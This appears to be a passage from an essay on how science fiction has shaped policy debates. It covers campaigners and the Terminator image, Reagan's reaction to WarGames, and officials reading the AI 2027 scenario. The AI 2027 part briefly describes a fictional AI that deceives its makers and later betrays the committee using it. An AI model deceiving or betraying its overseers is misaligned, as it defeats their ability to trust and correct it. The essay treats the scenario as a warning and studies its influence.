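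According to Carpenter, no campaigner used *RoboCop* or *The Terminator* in an argument on the floor of a United Nations meeting in Geneva in May 2014. The speakers who brought up science fiction supported autonomous weapons and wanted to portray the campaigners' case as hype. One expert began his slides with a picture from *Terminator 2* and promised to be "objective" rather than demonise the weapons. This tactic puts campaigners in a difficult position, because comparing their case to a film doesn't address whether a weapon can recognise a civilian.

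The campaigners decided to joke about the films and then move on. Their mascot is a friendly robot called David Wreckham, and they adopted the name "killer robots" because journalists already used such language. Marc Garlasco, a veteran of other disarmament campaigns, compared this to Tyrion Lannister's advice in *Game of Thrones* to wear an insult as armour.

Carpenter's account probably makes the campaign look more careful about fiction than it was. She wrote it partly to answer the charge of scaremongering, and her interviewees had reason to stress their legal arguments. In 2014 the campaign's coordinator, Mary Wareham, wrote "Robocop Hits the Right Messages" for the campaign's website and "Science Fiction May Become Reality with Killer Robots" for Human Rights Watch, and Carpenter's own 2016 article cites both.

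The films gave opponents a shared reference, since everyone in the argument knew what a Terminator was. A campaigner could use that picture to explain how real weapons differ from it, and a critic could use it to accuse the campaigner of believing the fiction. The Conversation's *Science fiction helps us deal with science fact* describes how researchers in other fields also treat science fiction as common ground with the public. It also cites research in which pictures of the Terminator helped interest people in policy on these weapons without distracting them from the real issues.

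Defence officials have used the same shorthand. Reynolds (2023) recalls that in 2016 General Paul Selva, then the second most senior American military officer, used the phrase "Terminator conundrum" to ask how anyone could know what a lethal machine was thinking. Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defence, wondered how the United States should respond if "our competitors go to Terminators" that decide faster than people do. A listener could take Work's question as a reason to ban such weapons or to build them first.

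### Reagan and *WarGames*

*WarGames* (1983) is the best-known case of a film about a dangerous computer affecting a government. In the film, the American military gives a computer control of its nuclear missiles because too many officers failed to launch them in a test. A teenager looking for new games dials into the computer and starts what he thinks is a simulation, and the computer nearly begins a real war. It plays noughts and crosses, then simulates thousands of wars, and stops when it learns that nobody can win.

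According to the journalist Fred Kaplan's *Dark Territory* (2016), President Ronald Reagan watched *WarGames* at Camp David on Saturday 4 June 1983. The following Wednesday, at a White House meeting about missiles and arms control, he described the plot to advisers and members of Congress. He then asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether something like it could really happen. Vessey looked into it and told him a week later, "the problem is much worse than you think". Fifteen months after the screening, Reagan signed the directive NSDD-145, which gave the National Security Agency a leading role in protecting government computers.

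Parts of this account have independent support. The Reagan Library's list of films includes the screening, and the directive is a public document. Lou Cannon's 1991 biography describes Reagan retelling the plot, as an example of how seriously he took films. But it leaves out the question to Vessey, so that question, Vessey's reply and the link to the directive rest mainly on Kaplan's reporting. Kaplan is a careful reporter, but he was writing more than thirty years later, and people tend to embellish good stories when they retell them.

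Even if every detail of the story is right, the film was not the only cause. Specialists had been warning about computer security since the 1960s. According to Kaplan, one of these specialists, Willis Ware, had advised the film's writers, so part of what alarmed Reagan was an expert's warning that reached him through the film. In the summer of 1983, a group of young hackers from Milwaukee was also in the news for breaking into computers at institutions including Los Alamos National Laboratory. The government might well have issued a similar directive even if Reagan had not seen the film.

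Selection also makes the story look more remarkable. The Reagans watched more than 300 films at Camp David. If each had a one in a hundred chance of preceding a related policy by coincidence, about three would have done so, and historians would remember those three. A single case can show that a film reached a decision-maker and started a conversation, but not how often this happens.

In September 1983, a House subcommittee watched a clip from *WarGames* at a hearing on computer break-ins. The following year, a House report on a computer crime bill cited the film as a realistic picture of how a personal computer could dial and gain access to other machines. The film helped legislators explain a problem that most voters had never encountered, which is close to an enabling effect.

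Both branches of government focused on the teenager and how to keep people like him out of computers. The film also raises the question of whether anyone should give a computer control of nuclear missiles. Politicians can be impressed by a story about a machine in charge and still respond to a different part of it.

### *AI 2027* in Washington

In May 2025, Vice President J. D. Vance told Ross Douthat of the *New York Times* that he had read *AI 2027*, a scenario published weeks earlier in which an American company's AI deceives its makers. Douthat asked whether the United States could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he did not know, because China might carry on if America stopped.

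Fear of China is also one of the main reasons the committee in the scenario's "race" ending keeps using the AI that later betrays it. Kokotajlo and his colleagues wrote that ending as a warning, but a reader can believe the danger is real and still find the committee's reasoning sound. In July 2025, the administration published its AI Action Plan, titled *Winning the Race*. The following month, David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI, wrote that "doomer narratives" of a single model rapidly improving itself into a superintelligence had been wrong.

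Vance's interview shows that the scenario reached one of the most powerful people in the country. It does not show what he thought about AI before he read the scenario, and people had often raised the problem of a race with China before then. To find an effect on policy, a historian would need drafts, memos or testimony from officials who changed a decision because of the scenario. The interview is also not evidence of public fear, because few voters read long technical forecasts, and those who do are probably already interested in AI.

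### Other stories about the future

Daniel Roher and Charlie Tyrell's 2026 documentary, *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist*, brought the same argument to cinemas. It follows Roher, who is about to become a father, as he asks what kind of world his child will live in. The film is closer to *AI 2027* than to *The Terminator* in its use of experts, but it gives viewers a person whose worry they can share. Ticket sales and reviews can't show whether it changed anyone's mind.

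Technology companies have their own reasons to want more cheerful stories about AI. In 2025, Google and the Hollywood company Range Media Partners announced AI on Screen, a programme to fund short films about people and AI. Press reports described it as an attempt to move beyond the usual frightening stories. One of its first films, *Sweetwater*, directed by and starring Michael Keaton, is about a man who returns to his childhood home and meets a hologram of his dead mother. A film like this could make AI seem less threatening, but it would not have helped the Budapest students much in describing a better society, because it is about a private encounter.

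The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that warns about the dangers of AI, held a worldbuilding contest that invited stories about a plausible, positive world in 2045 that had avoided the major crises. Vicsek and Pinter also recommend backcasting, a method in which a group agrees on a future it wants and works backwards to the steps that would lead there. A group worried about surveillance might start with a city in 2045 where AI runs the traffic lights but nobody can use it to follow a particular person. The group would then have to decide which recordings the city should never have kept, who could inspect the system, and what law would have been needed ten years earlier.

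Such exercises mostly take place among experts, so few people hear about the results. Vicsek and Pinter also warn that hopeful visions can serve the interests of technology companies and wealthy countries. For example, the maker of the traffic system might describe the same pleasant city but leave out the inspectors.
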